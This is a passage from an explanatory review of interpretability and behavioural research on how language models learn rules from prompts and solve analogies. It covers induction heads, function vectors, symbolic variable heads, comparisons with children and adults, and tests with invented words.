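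In a September 2026 reply, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, put worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. Each also placed the words, mostly names of fruit, on different squares, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one example to the next. Adding between 1 and 32 worked examples improved the accuracy of three Qwen3 models on every layout tested, and models from other families improved too. The examples helped even when their layout had a different shape from the one in the question.

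Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding worked examples and found little benefit. Matsutani and colleagues point out that those examples, at most three, all used the same arrangement of words. This could have led the models to copy or rule out answers instead of learning how to use a new map.

The worked examples didn't improve the map, since probes could recover which words were neighbours equally well with and without them. But the models encoded the map along different directions in their activations when the prompt included examples, so a probe trained on prompts with examples couldn't recover the map from a prompt without them. Attention in the middle and later layers also shifted from the example pairs towards the walk.

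Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the models used the map by erasing the part of the activations from which the probe read it. For comparison, they erased an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the right answer more, and this difference grew when the prompt contained worked examples. The examples therefore made the map more useful to the models, though Matsutani and colleagues describe its use as partial. They also found that the examples helped the models rule out wrong answers, so the rise in accuracy alone overstates how much the models had learned to use the map.

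## How models apply abstract rules internally

Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model answers "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its parameters. The model has to extract a rule from the examples and apply it to a new item, and researchers have traced parts of both steps to particular attention heads.

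### Copying what came next

The simplest of these heads, which Anthropic researchers named an induction head, continues a repeated sequence. Suppose "Daphne Barrington" appears in an article and "Daphne" then appears again. At the second "Daphne", the head attends to "Barrington", the token that followed the first "Daphne", and makes it more likely to come next. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the token before it. "Barrington" is therefore marked as following "Daphne", and the induction head attends to the token with that mark.

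Researchers find induction heads by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens and measuring how strongly each head attends from a token to the one that followed its earlier occurrence. Random tokens have no associations with each other, so only the repetition can guide the head. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear suddenly during training, around the time models get better at learning from the prompt.

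An induction head's rule is slightly abstract, since "what followed this token last time will follow it again" applies to any token. But the head can't complete "clean →" with "dirty", because "dirty" doesn't appear in the prompt.

### Carrying a task to a new word

To find the heads that carry a task such as "give the opposite", researchers spoil the examples. The prompt "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →" contains no consistent relation, so the model has little reason to answer "dirty". The researchers take one head's average output from prompts with good examples, insert it into the run on the spoiled prompt, and measure the effect:

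$$\text{effect} = P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{spoiled prompt, output replaced}) - P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{spoiled prompt})$$

Most attention heads score about zero, and a few score well above it. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is called a function vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that adding this vector to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model carry out the task.

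A function vector seems to specify a task, which the layers above it then carry out. A fixed shift, like the one that leads from "king" to "queen", could not turn words into their opposites in both directions. If a single shift $d$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", applying it twice would lead back to the start, so $2d$ would be zero, and so would $d$. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers.

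A function vector also encodes details unrelated to the task, such as the question's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) computed function vectors for seven relations, including opposites, cause and effect, and past tense. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles if one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice.

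Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format, and added those outputs together to make a "concept vector". In this model, the 20 best heads for each kind of vector did not overlap, and the 100 best had only six in common.

They compared the vectors on prompts that mixed two tasks. One prompt gave three pairs of opposites, then two translations into French, then "salty →". Left alone, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. These were the tokens that gained most when the researchers added a vector for "opposite":

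| Format the vector came from | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open question | The starts of two French words for "sweet" (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

This example makes the concept vectors look more effective than they were overall. They usually had smaller effects than function vectors taken from a matching format, and they did very little when the prompt contained no examples. Still, Llama has a representation of "opposite" that is fairly independent of how someone asks the question. The heads that contribute most to its answers are mostly different from the ones that carry this representation, and they encode the relation together with the format.

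### Replacing words with variables

Opposites are familiar, so a model could rely on what it knows about the words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used random tokens instead. For example, a model given "dax wif dax, lum tib lum, zop fep" has to continue with "zop", because the pattern is ABA. In the other pattern, ABB, the second token repeats. Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters completed 95% of the prompts correctly after two examples.

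Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

| Layers | Heads | What they do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Symbol abstraction heads | Find the earlier token that matches the last one in each example, and record its place | The final "dax" and the final "lum" both become A |
| Middle | Symbolic induction heads | Continue the sequence of variables from the earlier examples | After A and A, predict A |
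| Late | Retrieval heads | Fetch the token that fills this variable in the unfinished example | A is "zop" |

The early stage works because an attention head can use one kind of information to decide where to attend and copy another kind from there. A symbol abstraction head compares the tokens themselves but mainly copies the position of the match. "Dax" and "lum" therefore have similar representations, although the words are unrelated. For the last stage, the model must also have linked "zop" to the variable A. Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding a marker for the variable to the token's activations, as earlier research suggests.

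To test for variables, they paired prompts that have the same answer for different reasons:

- "dax wif dax, lum tib lum, zop fep" follows ABA, so the answer is "zop".
- "wif dax dax, tib lum lum, fep zop" follows ABB, so the answer is again "zop".

Researchers copied activations from the model's run on the ABB prompt into its run on the ABA prompt. If the activations stand for the word "zop", the answer shouldn't change. If they stand for the variable B, the model should choose "fep", the second token in the ABA prompt's unfinished example. Since "fep" is the wrong answer to both prompts, the model couldn't have got it by copying the other prompt's answer.

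A second test used two ABA prompts that differed only in the order of the last two tokens, "zop fep" and "fep zop". The variable is A in both, so the answer should change only if the copied activations carry the word itself.

The score for each swap is the change in the model's preference for "fep" over "zop":

$$s = \big[\ell'(\text{fep}) - \ell'(\text{zop})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{fep}) - \ell(\text{zop})\big]$$

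Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, the raw value that the model converts into a probability, and $\ell'$ is the logit after the swap. A score of $s$ means that the swap multiplies the odds of "fep" against "zop" by $e^s$.

Judging by the colour scales of Yang and colleagues' charts, the strongest single heads scored about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval, which means they multiplied the odds by roughly 1.6, 2.7 and 3.3. One head is therefore unlikely to decide the answer. Swapping a whole layer's output at one position had larger effects, up to about 1.5 in the test for variables (multiplying the odds by about 4.5) and 5 in the test for words (about 150).

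The effects appeared where the three-stage account predicts. Variables mattered in the early layers at the last token of each example. At the end of the prompt, variables mattered in the middle layers and the word itself mattered in the late layers. Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers did comparable damage only once nearly all of them were off.

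Symbolic induction heads differed from ordinary induction heads, as heads' scores on the two measures had a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the measure used to find function vectors. On this task, a function vector seems to be largely the output of symbolic induction heads, which predict the next variable.

Yang and colleagues extended the tests to 13 models and found similar mechanisms in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. GPT-2 models performed poorly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words, although Yang and colleagues note that models may use different heads for different tasks. If so, the same three-stage design recurs within the network, rather than a single set of heads handling every abstract rule.

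### What makes the variables emerge

Nobody programmed these heads into Llama, so they must have developed because of the transformer's design or its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the Llama study, tried to separate the effects of design and data. They trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on prompts with a single example, such as "dax wif dax lum tib", where the answer is "lum".

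To test for variables, they averaged the activations at the example's third token, separately for ABA and ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average, added the other, and counted how often the network switched to the opposite rule's answer. They call this the flip rate. It depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

| What they varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
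|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that only ever fill one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The networks trained on 200 prompts couldn't answer new prompts at all, so their flip rate isn't very informative. The last row is more useful. If "dax" and "lum" only appear as A in training, a network can recognise the third token as an A-type word and pick the A-type word from the query, without comparing tokens. Networks trained this way answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with a larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

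With very small vocabularies, networks first learned a statistical shortcut and developed variables only much later. For a vocabulary of 50, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as much training to rise as accuracy did. A network with 0.5 million parameters instead of 86 million skipped this phase, and its flip rate was already 96% when it first mastered the task. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity to learn the shortcut. This result is good evidence for Hinton's compression argument, and clearer evidence than the experiments on invented analogies, where the narrowest networks did worst.

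Architecture mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed three transformer features that might favour variables, one at a time, the flip rate stayed between 90% and 100%. A plain network without attention also reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

However, the flip rate is a fairly easy test. With two rules, a network only needs to represent whether the third token matches the first or the second. The small transformers also formed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they kept the query's two tokens in separate directions of the activations and, for one of the rules, rotated these directions so that the correct token ended up where the output layer would read it. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require more varied rules.

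Ordinary text has a huge vocabulary and many patterns, which should favour learning general rules with variables. But its words also tend to appear in the same roles. Jane Austen is nearly always the one who wrote something, and *Persuasion* is nearly always the thing written. A model trained on such text can therefore often rely on the usual roles of particular words instead of a general rule.

### Finding a relation and failing to use it

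Lee and colleagues studied prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the correct answer is "George Orwell". They kept only analogies for which the model stated both facts correctly when asked directly. They also dropped any that the model could complete with "Jane Austen" removed, because a strong association between *1984* and Orwell would be enough to answer them. A wrong answer to a remaining prompt therefore points to a failure to apply the analogy rather than a missing fact.

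They blocked attention from the end of the prompt to one item at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" hardly mattered, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers did. By those layers, the model had apparently already gathered the information it needed about the first pair at "Jane Austen".

To find out what the activations for "Jane Austen" contained, the researchers inserted them into another prompt, which listed pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of". If the model then produced "author of", the activations contained the relation. The relation was present much less often when the model had got the analogy wrong, but general facts about the items were present whether it was right or wrong.

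Some errors had causes other than a missing relation. For three relations (author, composer and official language), Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from an analogy the model had solved. If the model still failed, they copied the activations from the pair's second item to the word "as", to help the relation reach the rest of the prompt.

| | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
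|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed by a better first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors fixed by copying activations | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| All errors fixed by either step | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The copying results suggest that a model can represent the relation and still fail to apply it. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues report whichever combination of layers worked best. People, by contrast, usually find the relation hard to identify but fairly easy to apply. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may fail less often or in other ways.

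For stories, the researchers looked for pairs of tokens that were each other's closest match across the two texts. In one pair of analogous stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". An analogy between heat and neutrons would require the same kind of match. The matching correlates with success, but the researchers didn't test whether disrupting it changes the model's choice of story.

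McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, claim a larger gap between what models represent and what they answer. One of their tasks uses parallel phrases from Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The task is to rank candidate phrases with the true parallels first, and a perfect ranking scores 1. A probe on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93, while the model itself scored 0.18 when asked to rate the candidates.

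The gap between the probe and the prompted model is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, better than the probe. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, which removed that cue. The prompted model also ranked the true parallel above a false one in only 47% of pairs, about chance, so it may have been too small to follow the instructions.

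When the task was to match stories that illustrate the same proverb, the gap disappeared, and both the probe and the prompted model scored about 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82 when prompted, so the small model's difficulty doesn't indicate what larger models can do.

### Whether "symbolic" is the right word

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because a variable has the same representation whatever token fills it, and because it works as a pointer that the model uses to fetch content stored elsewhere. The swaps between ABA and ABB prompts support both claims, as does the use of random tokens, which leaves the model no word associations to rely on. These results are hard to explain if language models only recombine familiar phrases.

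But the variables keep traces of the tokens they stand for. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the early and middle heads across prompts, the outputs were similar mainly when the prompts shared a variable, but also to some extent when they shared a token. Yang and colleagues accept that the model only approximates the variables in a computer program, where $x$ works the same way whether it holds 3 or 7. They suggest that the traces might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

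The variables may also depend on the format of the prompt. Yang and colleagues changed the tokens in the ABA task but kept the format fixed, and nobody has shown that models represent A the same way in different formats. The symbolic induction heads largely coincide with the heads that produce function vectors, and Opiełka and colleagues found that these vectors change drastically with the format.

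In these prompts, A is always the first token and B the second, so a variable is hard to distinguish from a position in the example. "Pointer" would therefore be a safer word than "symbol". Pointing to a position and retrieving the token there is a real abstraction, and it works for words the model has never seen together. Matching a compost heap with an atom bomb requires a different kind of variable, such as "the thing whose release speeds up the process". A model would have to assign that role from what the text says about causes, because no token's position or repetition marks it.

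## Analogy tests that compare models with people

The pointers that Yang and colleagues traced inside Llama handle patterns of three tokens. Psychologists have spent decades testing people on harder analogies, mostly with problems that need little knowledge and have an answer most people agree on. Researchers can give the same problems to a language model and compare its answers with people's. The comparison shows which analogies the model can solve and which changes to a problem lead it to wrong answers, but not how it reaches its answers.

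### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, compared GPT-3 with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used a version called text-davinci-003, from late 2022. These items follow the rules of two of their four tests:

| Test | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | a b c d becomes a b c e. What does i j k l become? | i j k m |
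| Letter strings, harder | a b c d becomes a b c e. What does i i j j k k l l become? | i i j j k k m m |
| Letters to words | a b c becomes a b d. What does "cold cool warm" become? | cold cool hot |
| Digit matrix | 3, 5, 7 / 1, 3, 5 / 5, 7, ? | 9 |
| Digit matrix, harder | 7 1, 8 9, 6 3 / 6 9, 7 3, 5 1 / 5 3, 6 1, ? | 4 9 |

In the last item, the left-hand digits fall by 1 down each column, and the right-hand digits in every row are 1, 3 and 9 in some order. Solvers had to write out their answers, so guessing would almost never work.

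GPT-3 did better than the average student on both tests, with an odds ratio of 1.88 for the matrices and 1.76 for the letter strings. If students had solved 60% of the matrices, a ratio of 1.88 would put GPT-3 at about 74%. Students varied a lot, and one solved every matrix. In a replication, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) got the same result on the matrices with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model.

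The third test used multiple-choice word analogies such as "drive is to car as burn is to ?". GPT-3 matched or beat people on three published sets, including one from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and scored slightly below them on a fourth. These results are weaker evidence of reasoning because static word vectors can solve many analogies of this type.

The matrices are better evidence, since Webb and colleagues invented the format for the study, so it can't have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of problem, with a correlation of 0.70 for letter strings and 0.39 for matrices. But some difficulties affected GPT-3 much more than the students. In some matrices, one cell combines the digits of two others, as in "7", "7 4", "4". When the digits appeared in scrambled order instead of lining up, the students' odds of success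 fell to about half and GPT-3's to about a seventeenth, which suggests that GPT-3 depended much more on the layout.

GPT-3 did worse than the students on the fourth test, which used stories written by the psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to get some to find out. He can't reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl called Cindy sees some records that look bad, wants to buy them to check, and can't afford them. In the decoy, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. Both Cindy stories contain much the same events, but only in the first do the events have the same causes as in the mule story.

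When the stories involved different characters and objects, as these do, the rate at which GPT-3 chose the right match wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance. Over a quarter of the students got every story right. GPT-4, released in 2023, chose the right match in 27 of 36 trials. Of the four tests, this one is the most like comparing a compost heap with an atom bomb, because the answer depends on cause and effect.

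Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a classic problem about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumour with radiation. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, so the intended answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress along several roads, it gave the intended answer and explained that the army corresponds to the rays. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the solution until they prompted it to consider the earlier stories, a hint that people often need too.

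This trial was informal, and GPT-3 may have recalled the pairing of the doctor and the general, since psychology textbooks often print the two stories together. The trial also didn't test whether GPT-3 could find a useful comparison in memory, as people sometimes do, because the prompt included the general's story. Hinton's question to GPT-4 likewise named both the heap and the bomb. If models contain hundreds of analogies that nobody has noticed, as Hinton believes, people still need a way to elicit them.

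### Shuffled alphabets

A person who understands "the next letter" can apply the idea to an alphabet in any order. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West gave GPT-3 a shuffled alphabet and found that it did much worse than people on nearly every type of letter-string problem. Lewis and Mitchell used the same idea in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) and then ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024).

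In the larger study, Lewis and Mitchell moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols. If "b" and "u" swap places, for example, the alphabet begins a u c d e, and the letter after "a" is "u". Every prompt included the alphabet. These are the average scores across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

| Added complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
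|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One, such as doubled letters | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models got worse as it became less familiar and did worst with symbols. The gap was smaller on harder problems, mainly because people did badly too. (GPT-3's 33% is slightly flattering, since it leaves out the symbols.)

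In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attributed the failures reported in the early critiques to difficulty with counting. They argued that solving these problems requires converting each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at keeping track of positions in a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it wrote programs to look up the positions without being told to. It then did about as well as people and much better than GPT-4 without code.

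Using code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, but it failed all 20 that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. Some of its mistakes followed a valid rule other than the intended one. For example, suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w in an alphabet that begins x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. Valid alternatives like this accounted for 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's early study.

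The researchers also told the version without code to give only an answer, while the version with code could reason in writing first, so some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. One result does suggest that trouble with counting caused some of the errors. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It solved the one problem where it used code to check the gap and got the other nine wrong.

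Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver doesn't need to know that "b" is the sixth letter, only which letter comes after it. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in their altered alphabets, it was right every time. An induction head could supply that answer by copying, because the alphabet is in the prompt. Their reply seems good for problems that move one step along the alphabet, because GPT-4 had the information it needed and often failed to use it in the analogy. Counting matters more when the sequence skips letters.

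Counting can't explain what happened with the digit matrices. Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, and in a separate test replaced the digits with symbols:

| | Original matrices | Missing cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Using symbols in place of digits hardly affected the models' performance, so their use of the rules didn't depend on particular digits. Performance did change a great deal when the gap was moved, even though GPT-4 could correctly identify the gap's position in a simple matrix. A network trained to continue text may apply a rule better when the answer comes at the end. The function vectors in Llama similarly encoded a relation together with the format of the question.

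GPT-4 also favored the first answer in the story test. It chose the right story in all 18 trials where that story came first, but in only 13 of 18 where it came second. People scored 78% in either order, below GPT-4's overall score of 86%. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the right answers so that they no longer resembled the original stories sentence by sentence, GPT-4's score fell to 72% and people's to 70%. With only 18 stories, GPT-4's larger drop could be due to chance.

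The altered problems show that GPT-3 and its immediate successors applied abstract rules unreliably, but not that they only recited answers, since 45% is high when random answers would almost never be right. The results are also weak evidence about current systems. Lewis and Mitchell asked the models for immediate answers, and when they published the study as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), they narrowed the title from large language models in general to the GPT series.

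### Children, animals and rows of stars

Claire Stevenson and colleagues, in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), compared models with children as well as adults. They used letter-string analogies in the ordinary alphabet, then the Greek alphabet, then a list of symbols. Children and adults easily applied what they knew to the unfamiliar material, but the models didn't, even though they were trained on vastly more text than a child has read.

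But people's flexibility has limits. Adults in Lewis and Mitchell's study also did much worse with symbols once a problem had one added complication. Lewis and Mitchell cited the children's study in 2024, so the models it tested are probably at least two years old.

The meaning of the items hardly matters in these tests, except in the stories and word analogies, but the comparison between compost and a bomb depends entirely on it. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) designed problems in which the solver has to use the meanings of words to work out a pattern in made-up symbols. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to find what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because lower case marks the stretched version of a shape.

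A solver could get this one right from the letters alone, since C C C, c c c, C C has an obvious continuation. Musker and colleagues therefore included problems where the symbols aren't enough:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| pants | H # H |
| glove | X # X |
| torso | V |
| foot | Z |
| head | M |
| shirt | V # V |
| hat | ? |

The shirt covers the torso and doubles the torso's symbol, so the hat must double the head's symbol, giving M # M. A solver who looked only at the symbols would have to guess among four reasonable answers and would be right a quarter of the time.

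In a second study, "horse" goes with four stars, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. "Human" should get two stars, because the number of symbols matches the number of legs and stars stand for mammals. A solver has to work out which of the many things they know about a horse matter.

The best models matched people on several versions of the first study. In the second, the best model did at least as well as people throughout, and better on the problems that combined properties, which people found hardest. It is very unlikely that any web page says a human is two stars, so a model has to combine what it knows about animals with a rule in the prompt. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that models can apply knowledge from text to an unfamiliar analogy.

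Reordering the examples or adding irrelevant lines, such as one pairing "pillow" with "A P", also confused the models more than it confused people. Musker and colleagues conclude that models show one possible way to produce human-level analogies, but probably not the way people do it. The problems are also simpler than the compost comparison in that legs and body coverings are single properties or relations, and none of the problems requires matching two chains of cause and effect.

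### Better answers than people give

In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve word analogies by completing a parallelogram in a mental space of concepts. The parallelogram formed by the word vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" comes from this theory. But the point that completes the parallelogram often lies closest to one of the three words in the question, and in those cases programs give the expected answer only because they exclude those words. A 2020 study by Peterson and colleagues also found that a cruder rule, such as picking a word similar to the third one, often described people's answers better than the parallelogram did.

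Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked whether the theory was wrong or people were just bad at thinking of good answers. They gave the 846 analogies from the 2020 study to six models: GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, two Qwen3 models and Gemma 3. They then had 390 people rate the answers from 1 to 7 without producing any of their own.

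Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 points, and the smaller Qwen3 model was level with people. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ?", some models answered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. But when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side, people's answers were just as good as the models'. People's average was lower because they also gave many less common answers that were poor.

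The better answers fitted the parallelogram more closely and used rarer words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people recognise as a good analogy, even if it doesn't describe how they come up with one. The results fit this conclusion well, but they don't show that the models compute parallelograms, because the researchers measured the fit in a separate set of static word vectors. Both the vectors and the models were trained on web text, which may explain some of the agreement.

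Liu and colleagues also argue that the models weren't copying, because most of the models' distinct answers never appeared among the human answers to the same question. This is weak evidence, since about 26,000 answers from an experiment are a very small sample of what people have written online.

### Shared mistakes

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found that models and people also make some of the same errors on questions about everyday situations. In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the choice is whether the painting is now north or south of him. It is still north, and the answer should be just as clear if the landmark is a city. Yet people were right 58% of the time about nearby objects and 64% of the time about distant ones. In another question, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The expected answer is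 that the soup gets colder, but people often got this wrong.

An analogy needs a relation that stays the same when the things it connects change. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 142 people and 46 models. People averaged 71%, and the types of question they found hard were also hard for Gemma 4 12B (correlation 0.89). Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors, since people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again.

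To find out what produced the resemblance, the researchers looked for neurons in the models that responded to a question's structure and others that responded to its content, and found both. Disturbing these neurons showed that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for making the models' answers resemble people's. This test goes further than Lupyan's earlier argument with Agüera y Arcas, in which they inferred a common process from similar errors. But nobody can run the same test on a person's neurons, so the claim about people still rests on behaviour.

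The strongest models' answers also matched people's less closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above people, while Gemma 4 12B, whose answers matched people's most closely, scored only 61%. Pattern matching that depends on content may describe mid-sized models and hurried people better than it describes the best current systems.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of analogy puzzles made of coloured grids, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule varies between puzzles, so memorising one solution doesn't help much with the next.

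Early language models did very poorly at this. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 1% when given the grids as text.

A newer system's high score on ARC or on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday questions doesn't show how much of its ability came from predicting text, because today's systems differ from GPT-3 in other ways too.

One difference is that GPT-3 had to answer immediately, within a fixed number of layers, while a current system can first write thousands of tokens of reasoning. It can propose a rule, check it against the example grids and try another if the rule fails. A system that guesses poorly at first can still succeed if it can recognise a wrong guess and has enough attempts. A high score then measures the whole search, but the claim about learning from text concerns only the network's contribution to that search.

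Companies also train these systems to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A network could learn from this to test its guesses, or to look for symmetry in a grid, even if ordinary text had taught it neither. The problems might include puzzles much like the ones in the test, since ARC has public examples. Alternatively, the extra training might mainly teach a network to use abilities it already had from text, and the final score would be the same.

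An experiment by Yun and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate ability from preparation. Besides ARC, they tested Llama 2 on text versions of two simpler puzzles. In the first, the solver sees which objects switch on a light and works out the effect of the others. The second resembles the digit matrices, with shapes in place of digits. Llama 2 did no better than guessing on either puzzle. It scored 26% on the first, where guessing would give 33%, and 13% on the second, where guessing would give 12.5%.

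They then trained only the input vectors that represent each token, leaving every layer above them unchanged. Llama now did about as well on these puzzles as when they adapted the whole network, and nearly perfectly on some. The layers had only Llama's original training, so they must already have been able to do much of the necessary computation. Llama had failed earlier largely because of how the input vectors represented the puzzles.

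A further test makes this look less like abstract reasoning. Yun and colleagues first trained the input vectors on one kind of shape puzzle, then moved to new kinds. The first round made the new puzzles much quicker to learn, and training on 80 examples then worked nearly as well as training on 8,000. But the first round helped almost as much when its answers were randomly shuffled and so taught no rule, which means most of the benefit came from getting used to the tokens.

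A model without reasoning training can therefore score low despite having an ability that pretraining produced, and a high score after reasoning training can reflect abilities that pretraining didn't produce. To separate the effects of the two kinds of training, researchers would need to test the same network before and after reasoning training, with the same limit on output length and with rules invented for the test. They could do this with open models whose developers release both versions. Long reasoning isn't necessary for every kind of analogy, since a version of the larger Qwen3 model that answers without it did nearly as well as the two OpenAI reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' study.

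Even the 2023 result for GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of predicting text. OpenAI had further trained the version tested, text-davinci-003, on human feedback, and some of its predecessors on computer code. Webb and colleagues found that earlier versions did well on some of the tests but that text-davinci-003 was particularly strong, and they concluded that several factors had contributed. They still expect models to learn analogy from text, because people use analogies constantly when they write, and a network that predicts their writing well probably has to follow those analogies.

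## Tests with invented words

Invented words appear in no training document, so a model responding to them is much less likely to be recalling an answer. If it handles "dwushed" sensibly, it must be using the surrounding words or the word's resemblance to real ones. One set of experiments suggests that models infer a surprising amount from the surrounding structure, while another suggests that they rely on remembered examples.

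### From nonsense to English

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas take an English passage and replace most of its nouns, verbs and other content words with random made-up strings. They keep the word order, numbers, function words such as "the" and "for", and endings such as "-ed", so "He dragged a second chair" becomes "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". They try to avoid strings that resemble English words, because a reader could guess the meaning from the resemblance, as "slithy" in Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky* suggests "slimy". They then ask a model to translate the passage back into ordinary English.

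One passage came from an ESPN article about American football. They tested it on the day ESPN posted it, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have seen it in training:

| Original | Nonsense version | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
| coming off a career year | skerbing off a fegg weash | coming off a great season |
| 88 receptions for 884 yards | 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | 88 receptions for 884 yards |
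| with the Dolphins | with the Phlal | with the Eagles |
| years of relative mediocrity | weashs of plulk scrowth | seasons of steady growth |
| underpaid on his old contract | phrisped on his scybe thwique | put on waivers |
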